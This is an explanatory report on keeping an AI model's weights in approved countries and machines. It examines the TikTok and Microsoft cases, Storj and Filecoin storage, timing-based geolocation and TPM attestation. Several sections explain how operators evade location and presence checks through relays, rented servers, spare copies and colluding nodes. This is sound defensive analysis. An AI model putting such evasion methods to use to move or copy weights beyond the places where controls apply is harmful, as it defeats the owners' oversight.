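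Regulators can also do their own inspections, but their capacity is small. The Irish regulator made 13 site visits in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*. The visits included TikTok, restaurants and a doctor's surgery, but a visit to an office in Ireland is unlikely to reveal a forgotten database in China.

### Supervised engineers on American defence systems

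A US case involved remote use of systems, with no reported error about where data was stored. In July 2025, Renee Dudley of the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft met this requirement with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands on the foreign engineers' behalf. Some escorts told ProPublica that they lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful command. The reports described a risk of spying or sabotage but did not establish that either had happened.

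Microsoft replied that the arrangement followed government rules and that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems. Within days of the report, it said that teams in China would no longer provide technical support for the department's cloud. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had mentioned the escorts in a security plan it submitted to the department, but had not disclosed there that the engineers were in China. In August, the department ordered an outside audit at Microsoft's expense.

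The contract led to an arrangement that met the rule on paper, and the government's review of the paperwork did not stop it. Publicity ended it in less than a week, probably because Microsoft had a large customer to lose and could move the work elsewhere. Because its parent company and many of its engineers are in China, TikTok had much more to lose by cutting off access, and it went to court.

### From user records to Model M

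The owner of Model M could adopt the High Court's approach to proof. Since no owner can prove that an extra copy does not exist, a contract could require the operator to show continuously that its controls work. The contract could also treat a gap in that evidence as a breach, so that the owner could act without first finding a stolen file.

The contract would also need an access rule, and "no remote access from country B" is too vague. Someone in B might send Model M a question, which gives B the use of the model but not the weights. They might restart the server it runs on, which may be harmless, although the escort system shows that a maintenance command can hide something worse if the person who approves it does not understand it. Or they might open the weights file, which can give B the model itself. An owner could permit some of these actions and forbid others, but software has to enforce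 the rule because a supervisor may not recognise the difference.

Searching for stray copies of Model M's weights should be easier than searching for stray user data was for TikTok. User records are scattered across databases and logs and change every day, while the weights stay the same, so a scanner can recognise them from their hashes. The scan would find copies an operator had kept by mistake, but a dishonest operator could encrypt a copy or change its number format so that the hashes no longer matched.

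Project Clover's method of hiding sensitive fields does not transfer well to model weights. A table of user records without names or phone numbers can still be useful to an analyst and is less dangerous to the users. Weights have no equivalent fields that an owner could remove and still leave an engineer with a working model.

Fines are also a weaker deterrent for model weights than for user data. If an operator thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, a €530 million fine has an expected cost of €53 million, and less if the operator can delay payment for years. That may deter an operator trying to cut costs, but not one with a buyer offering €100 million for the weights.

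The largest difference is what a late remedy can still protect. Stopping a TikTok transfer after several years protects the records that users have yet to create, and some of the old ones lose their value as people move house or change their habits. Mulcahy could reasonably weigh a short delay against TikTok's costs. With Model M, even a short delay is enough time to transfer the whole file. A suspension order issued the next day would stop further transfers, but whoever had the first copy could run the model for as long as it remained useful and make more copies.

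## Storj and Filecoin: storage on machines owned by strangers

Storj and Filecoin are storage networks in which anyone with spare disk space can be paid to run a node, so a customer may never learn who holds a file. Their designers expected some operators to cheat. Storj gives each node only a small piece of an encrypted file, while Filecoin gives an operator the whole file and requires the operator to prove every day that it still has its own copy.

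### How Storj splits and checks a file

Storj's client software encrypts a file, splits it and sends the pieces to many nodes. *Lessons Learned from Building a Global Decentralized Storage Network* (Willoughby, 2022) describes a server, called a satellite, that manages access, keeps the data reliable and pays the node operators. Storj runs satellites, and customers can run their own with the same open-source software.

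The client first cuts the file into segments of up to 64 MiB, so Model M becomes 14,902 segments. It encrypts each segment and then applies erasure coding, which adds redundancy without making full copies. Erasure coding treats the data as a curve. Two points are enough to draw a straight line, and more complicated curves need more points. Storj uses a curve that 29 points determine and stores 80 points from it, so any 29 of the 80 pieces can rebuild the segment (Zitzer, 2023, *Introducing Storj Select*).

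*[Tutorial] Run your own satellite (part 17)*, a guide on Storj's forum, has sample settings with the same numbers. The client starts 110 uploads and stops when 80 have finished, so that slow nodes don't hold it up. When a segment is down to 34 pieces, the satellite repairs it by having new pieces stored on other nodes. Storj's repair threshold was originally 35, according to *1411 Repair Download*, and was 52 by late 2020, according to *Future changes to Reed Solomon numbers*. The numbers also differ between customers, according to a reply in *Worrying statistics... (hopefully a mistake)*, so Model M's owner should ask which ones apply.

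With 80 pieces per segment, Model M takes up 2.76 TB, slightly less than three full copies would. It survives the loss of any 51 pieces from each segment, while storing three full copies protects against the loss of only two copies.

Splitting a file does not make its contents secret. Willoughby's slides show a short sentence divided into ten pieces, and the first four are plain fragments such as "tring to c". Without encryption, some of the nodes storing Model M would have readable fragments of its weights. The client encrypts the data, but a commenter in *Geofencing and advanced placement-constraint support #4227*, a forum discussion of Storj's location rules, points out that nothing in the protocol stops a customer from removing that step. When customers upload through Storj's hosted gateway, the gateway also handles the file before it is encrypted. The owner of Model M should encrypt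 the weights on its own machine before uploading them.

Storj audits nodes to catch those that have thrown pieces away. The satellite picks a random segment, asks the nodes for the same small slice of their pieces, and checks whether the answers fit one curve. It can identify wrong answers if enough of the others agree, so it needs no reference copy. Nodes that fail too often lose their place in the network and the pay that the satellite had held back. An audit shows that a node can produce its piece, but not where the piece is stored.

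### How a node gets its country

A Storj placement rule can combine a country with a tag, which is a statement about a node signed by a party the satellite's operator has chosen to trust. For Model M, the main lines might be:

```
filter: country("A") && tag("$SIGNER","approved","true")
selector: attribute("last_net")
invariant: maxcontrol("last_net", 1)
```

The filter determines which nodes may hold pieces. The selector spreads a segment's pieces over different "/24" blocks (groups of 256 neighbouring internet addresses), because nodes in the same block are probably in one place and could fail together. The invariant checks afterwards that no block has more than one piece of the segment.

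The signed tag is an improvement on CockroachDB's labels because an operator cannot create it alone. The evidence for a node's country is weaker. *Geofencing and advanced placement-constraint support (#4227)* (Elek, 2021), the design document, proposed that the satellite look up each node's internet address in a commercial database when the node checks in. Elek acknowledged that such databases contain errors, especially for the newer IPv6 addresses, but judged them good enough for a first version. He left the handling of nodes that later move abroad to future work.

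By March 2023, a piece of a file that a customer had restricted to the EU had turned up on a node that appeared to be in the United States. Raev (2023), in *storj/satellite/geoip*, explained that the satellite still listed the node as Swedish. MaxMind, the database company, had since reassigned the node's address to the United States, but the satellite only looked up a node's country again if its address changed. Raev changed the software to look it up at every check-in. The false label did not result from dishonesty by the operator, and the node may never have moved.

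The current rules also cover nodes that move and no longer match the filter. According to the tutorial, the satellite treats their pieces as misplaced and replaces them elsewhere. This restores the required number of pieces in permitted places, but it cannot make the old operators erase their disks.

A rule's wording can also cause errors. In the tutorial's examples, `country("EU")` means the EU's member states, while `continent("EU")` means geographic Europe, including Russia. Listing permitted countries is safer than listing forbidden ones, because a rule that only excludes a continent also admits nodes whose country is unknown. Some nodes have no known country because the database lists two for their address, the one where it is located and the one its users represent, as on a foreign military base. Storj's *maxmind test* shows that the satellite records no country when the two differ.

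### What operators gain from a false address

The satellite can detect the IP address a node answers from, but not where the node's disk is. An operator in country B can rent a small server in country A and forward all traffic through it, so that the node appears to be in A even if the database entry for the rented server is correct.

Most operators who do this are probably trying to get around the limit of one piece per address block, not the customer's country rule. Ten nodes in one block share the work that one node would get, but each can receive a full share if their addresses are in different blocks. In *An open letter to the Storj token community*, a forum thread from 2026, an operator describes traffic going through a server in the United States to a node in Europe, or the other way round. Another, in *SNOs with lots of data... How?*, complains that people with cheap, unlimited addresses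 have an unfair advantage. The false country is a side effect of trying to earn more, so it can appear even where nobody wants the data.

Renting servers costs money and slows the node down, which limits the practice. But a satellite can't easily tell one person with several rented addresses from several households that use them for ordinary reasons. In the tutorial's discussion, one poster thinks that nodes listed in different countries share a rented gateway. Another replies that an internet provider's routing could be the cause, and the thread doesn't settle which explanation is right.

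Storj's staff have been fairly open about these limits. In a discussion of Elek's design, a commenter wrote that Storj had "zero leverage on stopping a hard disk from being moved abroad". Elek agreed that location based on internet addresses might not satisfy hard legal requirements, but defended it as a starting point for better rules. For the owner of Model M, this method helps prevent honest mistakes but offers little protection against anyone willing to rent a server.

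### Nodes in certified data centres

Storj has a stricter class of nodes, called Storj Select, for customers with legal obligations. Nodes that meet set criteria receive certified tags, and placement rules keep a customer's pieces on tagged nodes during upload, download, audit and repair. Zitzer describes the first such group as US-only, in facilities with SOC 2 Type II certification. For that certification, an outside auditor reports on whether a company's controls, such as those over who enters the building, worked over a period of months.

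Requiring a certified data centre gives the owner a known company to inspect and sue, and operators can no longer qualify just by renting an address in the right country. It also makes it harder to move a disk secretly, because other staff might notice. But the auditor checks the facility's controls rather than tracking each piece of Model M, and the evidence is only as recent as the last audit.

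Hardware labels also need somebody to check them. In *Helping the network become profitable*, a forum poster asks how Storj could verify that a node has the solid-state disk it advertises. The software cannot inspect the hardware, but a signed tag can record the result of an inspection.

Strict rules also leave fewer nodes to choose from. According to a reply in *Storj bucket geofencing*, Storj had to approve each request for a country restriction and could not offer regions with too few nodes. It had turned down requests for the United Kingdom and India. With the sample settings above, a country needs at least 110 eligible nodes in separate address blocks for an upload to start with its full set of nodes.

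### How many operators could rebuild Model M

Under the rule as first stated, every machine with a copy had to be in a permitted place. On Storj, no single node has a copy, so the rule needs a version for pieces:

> **Rule for pieces:** for every segment, the nodes outside the permitted places together hold at most 28 different pieces.

The stray piece in Raev's case would satisfy this rule, though it would break one that forbids any piece abroad. In CockroachDB, one false label was enough to send all of Model M to country B. Here it would take 29 false labels for each segment, which is a large improvement when mistakes are independent but a smaller one when a single operator creates all 29.

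If the owner uses exactly 80 approved nodes, each node has one piece of every segment, and any 29 nodes together can rebuild the whole encrypted file. That would require 29 people to cooperate if each node had a different operator, but one person secretly running 29 of the nodes through rented addresses could do it alone.

A worldwide pool is harder to attack, because each segment goes to a different set of 80 nodes. Twenty-nine particular nodes will almost never hold 29 pieces of the same segment. If a group holds a share *f* of the network's pieces and the satellite assigns pieces at random, the chance that the group can rebuild a given segment is:

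> sum from *k* = 29 to 80 of C(80, *k*) × *f*^*k* × (1 − *f*)^(80 − *k*)

C(80, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pieces out of 80. For Model M's 14,902 segments this gives:

| Share of pieces held by the group | Chance for one segment | Result for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 3 billion | almost certainly nothing |
| 25% | 1.7% | about 250 segments |
| 50% | 99.5% | all but about 70 segments |
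| 60% | over 99.999% | the whole file, nine times in ten |

The group therefore needs roughly half the network. The number of people this requires depends on how concentrated ownership is. A poster in the open-letter thread counted about 30,000 nodes but only 3,577 payouts in a month, and guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of operators own 50 to 60 per cent of the capacity. If each payout went to a different operator, about 360 to 715 people would own half the network. This estimate is rough because one person can use several payment addresses. One operator reports holding 1,050 TB and knowing another who holds 3,000 TB, while the pieces of Model M total less than 3 TB.

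Restricting storage to one country helps control location but makes this problem worse, because it moves Model M from the worldwide pool towards the 80-node case. To limit the problem while keeping the restriction, an owner should ask for storage across many separate companies within country A and verify who owns them.

The attackers' chances also improve over time. Storj repairs about 10 per cent of segments a month, according to a post in the same thread, and each repair sends pieces to new nodes. Operators who leave can keep their old pieces, which the satellite no longer counts but which can still help a group reach 29. More operators may leave. In July 2026, Storj (2026) announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in the United States. It said the service would continue without interruption, but some operators have said on the forum that they will stop if they start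 losing money.

Whoever runs Storj's repair workers can gather enough pieces to reconstruct a segment without recruiting anyone. Storj's *File Repair* describes these workers as machines that download enough pieces of a segment to encode it again. In an example from Storj's *File Redundancy*, an 18 MB file stored in 36 pieces loses 12 of them, and a machine downloads 18 pieces, reconstructs the file and sends out the missing 12. At a repair rate of 10 per cent a month, the workers would process an amount of data equal to all of Model M in ten months. The owner should therefore ask where the repair workers are, as well as where the nodes are.

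Neither the repair workers nor a group of node operators would have custody of Model M without the key. The threshold is a second barrier in case the key later leaks.

### Filecoin's proof of replication

Filecoin's main storage method deals with a different kind of cheating. Suppose three operators each agree to keep a full copy of Model M, but they are really one person with three accounts. If the copies are identical, that person can keep one and use it to answer every test. Proof of replication removes the saving by making each copy different and slow to produce:

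1. The operator puts the data in sectors, which are containers of 32 or 64 GiB, and computes a fingerprint of each. Model M fills 30 of the smaller ones.
2. For each sector, the operator derives an ID from the fingerprint, its own account, the sector's number and a recent random value from Filecoin's blockchain, the public ledger that all participants share.
3. From the ID, the operator computes a mask as large as the sector. A 32 GiB sector takes 11 layers of about a billion blocks each. Every block is a hash that depends on earlier blocks, so adding processors does little to speed up the work, which takes hours.
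4. The operator combines the last layer with the data, block by block. The result is a copy encoded for that account and that sector only.
5. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the encoded copy. After a delay, the network picks random positions, and the operator supplies a short cryptographic proof that it did the encoding correctly there.

The tests continue for as long as the operator stores the sector. Every 24 hours, the network picks new random positions, and the operator has a 30-minute window to prove that it can read the encoded data there. An operator that kept only the original file would have to repeat hours of encoding every day, which costs more than storing the encoded copy, and it would miss the window and risk a penalty.

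If three accounts pass these tests for Model M, three distinct encoded copies exist, though they may not be quite complete, since random tests can miss small gaps. This is better evidence than the hash test of presence, which all three accounts could pass using one shared copy. These tests work best against the operator who is trying to cut costs.

The proof does not establish where any copy is. Half an hour is more than enough time to read a few blocks from a disk on another continent, so an operator with an office in country A can keep every disk in country B. All three copies could also be in the same room.

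The proof also cannot rule out a fourth copy. Filecoin's design gives operators a reason to make one, because decoding a sector means computing the mask again, which is slow. Operators who expect customers to download a file often keep an ordinary copy beside the encoded one. In 2025, Filecoin added a lighter test for data that customers need quickly. It checks an ordinary copy and does not require the slow encoding, so it cannot show that each copy is distinct.

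The encoding isn't encryption either, because the values that go into the ID are public and anyone who obtains the encoded copy can compute the mask and remove it. The owner of Model M must therefore encrypt the file before handing it over. Even then, a single Filecoin operator has the complete encrypted file, while on Storj at least 29 nodes would have to cooperate to reassemble it. The owner could split the file between Filecoin operators, but would have to arrange that separately.

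Storj, which competes with Filecoin, argues in *Why (Proof-of-) Replication is Bad for Decentralized Storage, Part 2* that extra copies are a poor way to protect against loss. In its example, a file is stored as eight pieces, any four of which can rebuild it, and the network keeps ten copies of each. That makes 80 stored pieces, only eight of them different. This also matters for secrecy, because four operators with different pieces could rebuild the file, while Storj's usual arrangement, which also stores 80 pieces, would require 29.

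### Testing location among strangers

Other nodes can check a node's country without trusting its address by timing its replies, because a signal cannot travel faster than light. Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz built such a system, VerLoc, and tested it on Nym, a privacy network that also runs on independently owned machines. In 2022 they reported a median location error of 60 kilometres. In simulations, VerLoc could detect and filter out false timings when up to 20 per cent of the nodes were dishonest.

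An error of 60 kilometres is small enough to distinguish Ireland from China, but not always France from Belgium. VerLoc also locates the machine that answers, and a storage node can answer from country A while its disk is in country B. A useful location test for Model M has to involve the stored data, so that fetching it from far away causes a measurable delay. Filecoin's 30-minute window is far too long to detect that delay.

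### Why serving the model ends the protection

To run Model M, a server has to collect 29 pieces of each of the 14,902 segments, or 432,158 pieces in all. It then rebuilds the file, decrypts it and loads the weights into accelerator memory. The server now holds a complete, readable copy, and whoever controls it may be able to take the weights without help from any storage operator.

As in CockroachDB and Ceph, the placement rule restricts only where data is stored. A customer in country B with the right credentials and key can download the pieces and rebuild Model M there, even though every stored piece remains in country A.

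These networks are therefore better suited to a backup than to a model in daily use. Someone who steals a disk from a Storj node would normally get at most a few encrypted pieces of any segment. The owner can keep the key off the network and use key release to limit which machines receive it.

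## Timing tests of where cloud copies lie

CockroachDB, the Irish regulator and Storj all relied on records of where data was, and those records could be wrong. An owner can get better evidence from round-trip time, the time between sending a request over a network and receiving the reply. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply proves that whatever sent it is close. The owner of Model M can set up a computer, called a landmark, at a known place and use it to time replies from the machines that should hold the weights.

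### The distance bound

Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Let *T* be the round-trip time in milliseconds and *p* the time the machine spends preparing its answer. The signal travels for *T* − *p* milliseconds and covers the distance twice, so the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies:

> *d* ≤ 200 × (*T* − *p*) / 2 = 100 × (*T* − *p*)

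Suppose a landmark in country A receives an answer from m1 after 6 ms, and m1 takes 1 ms to compute it. That leaves 5 ms of travel, so m1 is at most 500 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and routers add delays.

If the operator secretly uses a faster machine that needs only 0.2 ms of processing time, the signal has 5.8 ms to travel and the machine could be 580 km away. A cautious owner therefore subtracts only the shortest time any machine could need, or subtracts nothing, which gives 600 km here. The owner also has to assume a signal speed. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so if the operator has a chain of microwave towers, the machine in the original example could be nearly 750 km away. Few operators have such links, but an owner who is worried about them can use the higher speed.

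The test proves that m1 is in country A only if the circle around the landmark lies entirely inside A. If the nearest border is 150 km from the landmark, the answer must arrive within 1.5 ms, plus processing time.

An operator can make a machine look farther away than it is by delaying its answers. But if the operator can't prepare an answer in advance, it can't make the answer arrive before the signal has had time to cover the distance. The landmark prevents advance preparation by including a fresh random number in each question. A short response time is therefore good evidence that the machine is near, while a long one proves little, since the machine may be far away or on a slow network, or the operator may be delaying the answer.

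### From several bounds to a position

Distances from several landmarks can narrow the area where a machine could be. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a machine within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark. Circles drawn around the three towns at those distances overlap roughly in Belgium, so the machine must be there.

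Over long distances, timing tests usually give a maximum distance much larger than the true one. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes*, pinged a computer in Santa Clara, California, from Boston for a week, and no reply took less than 86 ms. That time shows only that the computer is within 8,600 km of Boston, about twice the true distance.

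Researchers can draw smaller circles by measuring how fast traffic travels between landmarks. At one landmark that Weinberg and colleagues use as an illustration, the top measured speed was 93.5 km per millisecond. At that speed, the 5 ms of travel in the example above would cover at most 234 km instead of 500. However, the smaller circle is reliable only if the operator's network is no faster than the landmarks' own. An operator with a faster link, such as a straight private cable, could be outside the circle.

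Some methods also assume a minimum distance for every delay, which turns each circle into a ring. A dishonest operator can then add delay to push the ring outwards, which may exclude the machine's true position. Congestion can have the same effect. When Weinberg and colleagues compared methods on volunteers' computers around the world, the simple ones worked better overall, and the data suggested that congestion was the reason.

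### VPN servers that were somewhere else

The best evidence that timing can expose false locations comes from virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN service passes its customers' traffic through a server, often in another country, so that the traffic seems to come from there. *As Advertised?* (Tkacik, 2018) describes how Zachary Weinberg used VPN servers to study web censorship from Pittsburgh. He noticed that his results did not match what volunteers inside one censored country had reported, so he and his colleagues set out to check where the servers were.

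The researchers tested 2,269 servers from seven services, which together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. One service advertised servers in North Korea and most other countries, leaving out only seven of the world's sovereign states. As landmarks, the researchers used computers in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network. About 90 per cent of the servers ignored pings, so the researchers opened ordinary web connections through them to the landmarks and allowed for the time between their own computer and the server. They timed three landmarks on each continent to identify the server's continent, then 25 more on that continent.

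A third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands. Commercial databases of internet addresses tended to match the services' false claims, because the databases rely partly on information that a VPN company can influence. Storj looks up its nodes' countries in such a database, so an operator who controls how their own addresses are registered might not even need to rent a server in the right country.

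In a larger study published in December 2025, IPinfo (2025), a company that sells location data for internet addresses, reported mismatches between claimed and measured server locations at 17 of 20 VPN providers. *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* (Dowling, Martins and Donnini), in its version updated in April 2026, describes tests of about 150,000 addresses. Only Mullvad, IVPN and Windscribe matched their claims everywhere. The researchers never found a real server in 38 of the countries that at least one provider advertised.

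The study's measurements for the Bahamas show that a nearby landmark can settle whether a server is where its provider says it is. Five providers offered servers there, but all five servers were in the United States. ExpressVPN's server replied to a computer in Miami in 0.15 ms, so by the distance bound it was within 15 km of that computer. Nassau, the Bahamian capital, is about 300 km from Miami.

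Dowling and colleagues also found about 8,000 addresses that widely used databases placed in the wrong country. In a sample of 736 disagreements, the median distance between the two locations was about 3,100 km. IPinfo has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors are wrong, but anyone who can use public measurement tools can repeat these timings. A mismatch is not always a lie, since a provider may disclose that a location is "virtual".

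*Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), an academic study, found that 48 of 221 VPN servers in one experiment, and 15 of 118 in another, were outside the claimed country. The study is only partly independent because it used IPinfo's data alongside its own timing checks. These proportions are lower than those from 2018, but the study covered only 14 countries, so the difference does not show that providers have become more honest.

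VPN companies had a financial reason to give false locations, as does the operator who cuts costs by putting a copy of Model M on cheap hardware in country B. But most VPN companies had little reason to prepare for timing tests, because a false database entry was enough for customers who wanted to watch foreign television. An operator who stands to gain a valuable model may try harder to defeat timing tests.

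### Timing an answer that needs the file

Like VerLoc, a ping locates only the machine that answers, so a relay in country A could reply for m1 while the disk with the weights is in country B. A separate test for the file's presence would not reveal this, because the disk in B would have plenty of time to pass it.

The owner can have the landmark run the hash test of presence and time each answer. If a relay has to fetch the block from a disk 2,000 km away, its answer arrives at least 20 ms late.

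Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011), in *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, developed a theoretical framework for checking that a cloud provider keeps copies of a file far enough apart that no single disaster would destroy them all. In an experiment, they used it to correctly identify which site of CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery service, was serving test computers across the continental United States. This was easier than finding a machine that could be anywhere, because they only had to pick a site from the provider's list and Amazon was not trying to mislead anyone.

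In 2013, Gondree and Peterson published a method for estimating a server's location anywhere on a map. It first measured delays between landmarks to establish how delay grew with distance, then measured delays from the landmarks to the server. In a later comparison, *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) put the method's median error at 166 km, with nine in ten errors below 626 km. That is accurate enough to tell one continent from another, but an error of 400 km, roughly the distance from Paris to Geneva, could put a server in the wrong country. A later method cut the average error to 88.5 km by timing file transfers instead of pings and by using nearer landmarks to narrow down the server's location.

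Hard disks make these tests less precise. Bowers and colleagues measured how long hard disks took to read a random 64 KB block. The average was around 6 ms, and the slowest read took 132 ms. A signal can travel to a site 600 km away and back in 6 ms. If the owner allows 6 ms for reading, an operator could replace the hard disk with flash storage, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond, and keep the copy nearly 600 km farther away than the owner thinks.

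The remedy is to allow only as much time as the fastest available storage needs, even though an honest operator with slow disks would then fail the test. Model M's owner is better placed than most, because machines that serve the model already have its weights in memory. The owner can require answers from memory and allow almost no reading time.

Asking for random blocks catches an operator who keeps only part of the file nearby, just as it catches one who has lost part of it. Congestion may explain one late answer, so the owner should look at how often new blocks arrive late.

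### Timing the disks

Bowers and colleagues took their disk measurements for a test of hardware, which they call a Remote Assessment of Fault Tolerance (RAFT). A customer may pay for storage on three drives, so that the file survives if one fails, while the provider saves money by using two. RAFT detects the missing drive because two drives take longer than three to read the same blocks:

1. The customer and the provider agree which blocks belong on which drive. Erasure coding adds enough redundancy to rebuild the file if a drive fails.
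2. The customer names one random block on each drive. An honest provider reads all three at once, but a provider with two drives has to read two blocks from the same drive.
3. The contents of those blocks determine which three blocks come next. The provider cannot see the whole list in advance and sort it into a faster order.
4. After many rounds, the provider returns a single hash of everything it has read. The customer checks the hash and the total time.

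With a 1 GB file and 175 rounds, the test took about one second for the honest set-up with three drives and almost 400 ms longer for the dishonest one with two. The researchers allowed up to 300 ms for changes in network delay, so the difference was still detectable. With a 100 MB file, the gap shrank to 14 ms. With a 10 MB file, it disappeared because the dishonest provider could quickly read the whole file into memory. Model M is a thousand times larger than the 1 GB file, so reading it all into memory would be harder, unless the provider keeps the weights there anyway.

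Bowers and colleagues also tried a simple version of the test on Mozy, a commercial backup service. Mozy returned 500 random blocks of a 64 GB file in 2.449 seconds, including network delays, while a fast drive in the researchers' laboratory took 3.451 seconds. They concluded that Mozy had spread the file over at least two drives. This assumes that no single Mozy drive was that fast, which was reasonable because a Mozy system architect had confirmed that the service used only rotating disks.

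The assumption is weaker today. In 2011, most flash storage cost more than $2.00 per gigabyte, compared with $0.07 for a hard disk, so a provider that wanted to save money would not have bought flash to pass a test. Flash is now common in servers, and one flash drive can answer faster than three hard disks.

RAFT was also not meant to stop a malicious provider, which could encrypt every block and keep the only key on one extra drive. The provider would answer almost as fast as before, but losing that drive would make the file unrecoverable. According to Bowers and colleagues, no efficient test can tell this arrangement from an honest one.

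For the hardware part of Model M's rule, timing can show that a machine is at least as fast as promised. Suppose the operator labelled m5, which has a hard disk, as having flash storage. A hundred reads, each depending on the one before, would take about 0.6 seconds on its disk and about 0.01 seconds on flash, provided the blocks were not already in memory. But a faster machine can delay its answers, so timing cannot prove that m1 is of the approved type. Nor can it detect security features that don't affect speed, and those may be why the owner approved that type.

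The owner cannot also use RAFT's time limit to check location. An allowance of 300 ms corresponds to a distance of 30,000 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

### Locating the machine that runs the model

Ider and Laurent built GeoFINDR to locate the virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a cloud customer rents, because that is where encrypted data becomes readable. They consider it pointless to locate the stored data, because cloud providers duplicate data to keep it available and people can carry disks from one place to another. The same reasoning applies to Model M.

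The customer runs GeoFINDR inside the virtual machine. A test from outside may reach only the provider's gateway, whereas a program on the inside measures the whole path, including the provider's internal network. It works as follows:

1. The program picks about 15 widely spaced RIPE Atlas landmarks around the position the provider has declared, and pings them.
2. RIPE Atlas landmarks constantly time one another and publish the results. For each of the chosen landmarks, the program looks up which others have a delay similar to its own.
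3. The landmarks that match most often are probably near the machine. The program times these as well and calculates a weighted centre, which becomes its estimate.
4. If the estimate is more than a set distance, such as 100 km, from where the search started, the program starts again from the new position.

This avoids a single fixed conversion from delay to distance, which can be badly wrong. Landmarks with a round-trip time of about 20 ms from one example landmark were between 250 and 1,100 km away from it.

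Ider and Laurent tested GeoFINDR on a computer at their campus in Evry, 25 km south of Paris, which played the part of the virtual machine. They declared 24 positions for it, the true one and 23 false ones from Paris to Melbourne. With one of the best settings, the average error was 22.6 km and a test took about 50 seconds. They then removed all landmarks in the Paris area, which left the nearest ones in Reims and Tours, 135 and 185 km away:

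| Landmarks near Paris | Declared position | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | True | 22.1 km | 34 s |
| Yes | False (average of 23) | 22.4 km | 87 s |
| No | True | 303.8 km | 397 s |
| No | False (average of 23) | 164.3 km | 244 s |

The small errors don't show that the program would do as well elsewhere. All 24 positions were for the same computer, which Ider and Laurent also used to choose their settings. An error of 22 km is also close to the distance between Evry and Paris, so the program may have found only the cluster of landmarks around Paris. That would still be accurate enough for a rule about countries.

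Without the nearby landmarks, only 4 of the 24 estimates were within 50 km of the truth. Ider and Laurent argue that GeoFINDR could still detect lies, because the false positions were on average 3,407 km from Evry and the program's estimates of that distance averaged 3,445 km. But those averages mostly reflect distant places like Tokyo and Melbourne. When the declared position was true, the program placed the computer 304 km from it, so with the 100 km threshold an honest operator would have seemed to be lying. Raising the threshold above 304 km would avoid that, but could miss a move from Paris to Brussels.

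For practical use, Ider and Laurent recommend that customers set up their own landmarks. Model M's owner knows which sites it has approved, so it could put a landmark near each site. That would be particularly useful in Africa, where Weinberg and colleagues found only a few RIPE Atlas landmarks of the most reliable kind.

GeoFINDR has not yet been tested against an operator who tries to defeat it. In the experiment, a false declaration of location changed only the point where the search began, and nobody delayed or rerouted the signals. Ider and Laurent left VPN tunnels, tampering and dark fibre (private cables that can be faster than the public internet) for later work.

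Tampering is the most serious of these because the program runs on the operator's hardware. The operator can make distant landmarks seem close if it can change the virtual machine's clock or answer pings in place of the landmarks. The rule that an operator can add delay but not remove it holds only when the owner's equipment measures the delay.

In a safer test, the landmark sends the queries, times the replies with its own clock, and accepts only replies signed with a key that cannot leave the tested machine. Proposals for checking the location of AI chips use this approach.

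### Copies that never have to answer

Suppose m1 returns the right blocks of Model M within 1 ms. The owner then knows that the weights, or something from which m1 can compute the answers, were within 100 km of the landmark at that moment. If the operator then copies the weights to m4 in country B, m1 will still answer just as quickly. Landmarks in B cannot detect m4 either, because nothing forces m4 to reply.

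A second copy can also keep a false label from being detected. Suppose m3 is labeled as being in A but is really in B. The operator can keep another copy near the landmark in A and use it to answer tests of m3. A signing key inside m3 would stop this, because each answer would have to travel to B to be signed and would arrive late. Proof of replication, Filecoin's method of making every copy different, would make it harder to use one copy to answer for several, but neither measure would reveal m4.

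A good timing test replaces a recorded machine's location label with a measurement. It cannot add missing machines to the record or restrict remote use.

Some early work avoided the problem of extra copies by assuming that the provider only wanted to save money. Ider and Laurent write that Gondree and Peterson's method assumes that cost will deter the provider from keeping several copies of the same data. They reject this assumption as unrealistic, since providers can easily run several virtual machines or copy them.

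The assumption is particularly weak for model weights. Even at the hard-disk price Bowers and colleagues gave in 2011, storing all of Model M would cost about $70. An operator could keep one copy in A to pass the timing tests and run the model on less expensive accelerators in B, saving far more on hardware and electricity than the copy in A would cost.

The owner could try to prevent this by timing the model's answers, which a disk alone cannot produce. But a large model often needs 10 ms or more to generate one word, and a signal can travel 1,000 km and back in that time. To locate the accelerators more precisely, the owner would need a signed reply from them.

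## Location tags in hardware and data sealed to a policy

Timing tests can locate a machine that answers quickly, but they are of little use for a backup in archive storage, and they cannot prove what type of machine answered. Attestation and key release can help with these problems. The signed statement used in attestation often comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that records a machine's start-up state. A TPM cannot detect its own location, so a person or another system has to supply it.

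### What a TPM report contains

Suppose the owner of Model M wants to check the software on m1:

1. As m1 starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. The chain goes from the firmware to the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Nothing checks the first program, so the owner has to trust it.
2. The TPM adds each hash to one of its registers.
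3. The owner's checking service, called the verifier, sends m1 a fresh random number.
4. The TPM signs the register values and the random number with a key that stays in the chip. This signed statement is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the register values with a list of approved ones.

Software can add to a register but cannot overwrite it. The TPM hashes the old value together with each new measurement:

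> new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every program in the chain and the order in which they ran. If a technician installs the wrong hypervisor on m1, the value will not match the list. The random number stops anyone from presenting last month's quote as today's.

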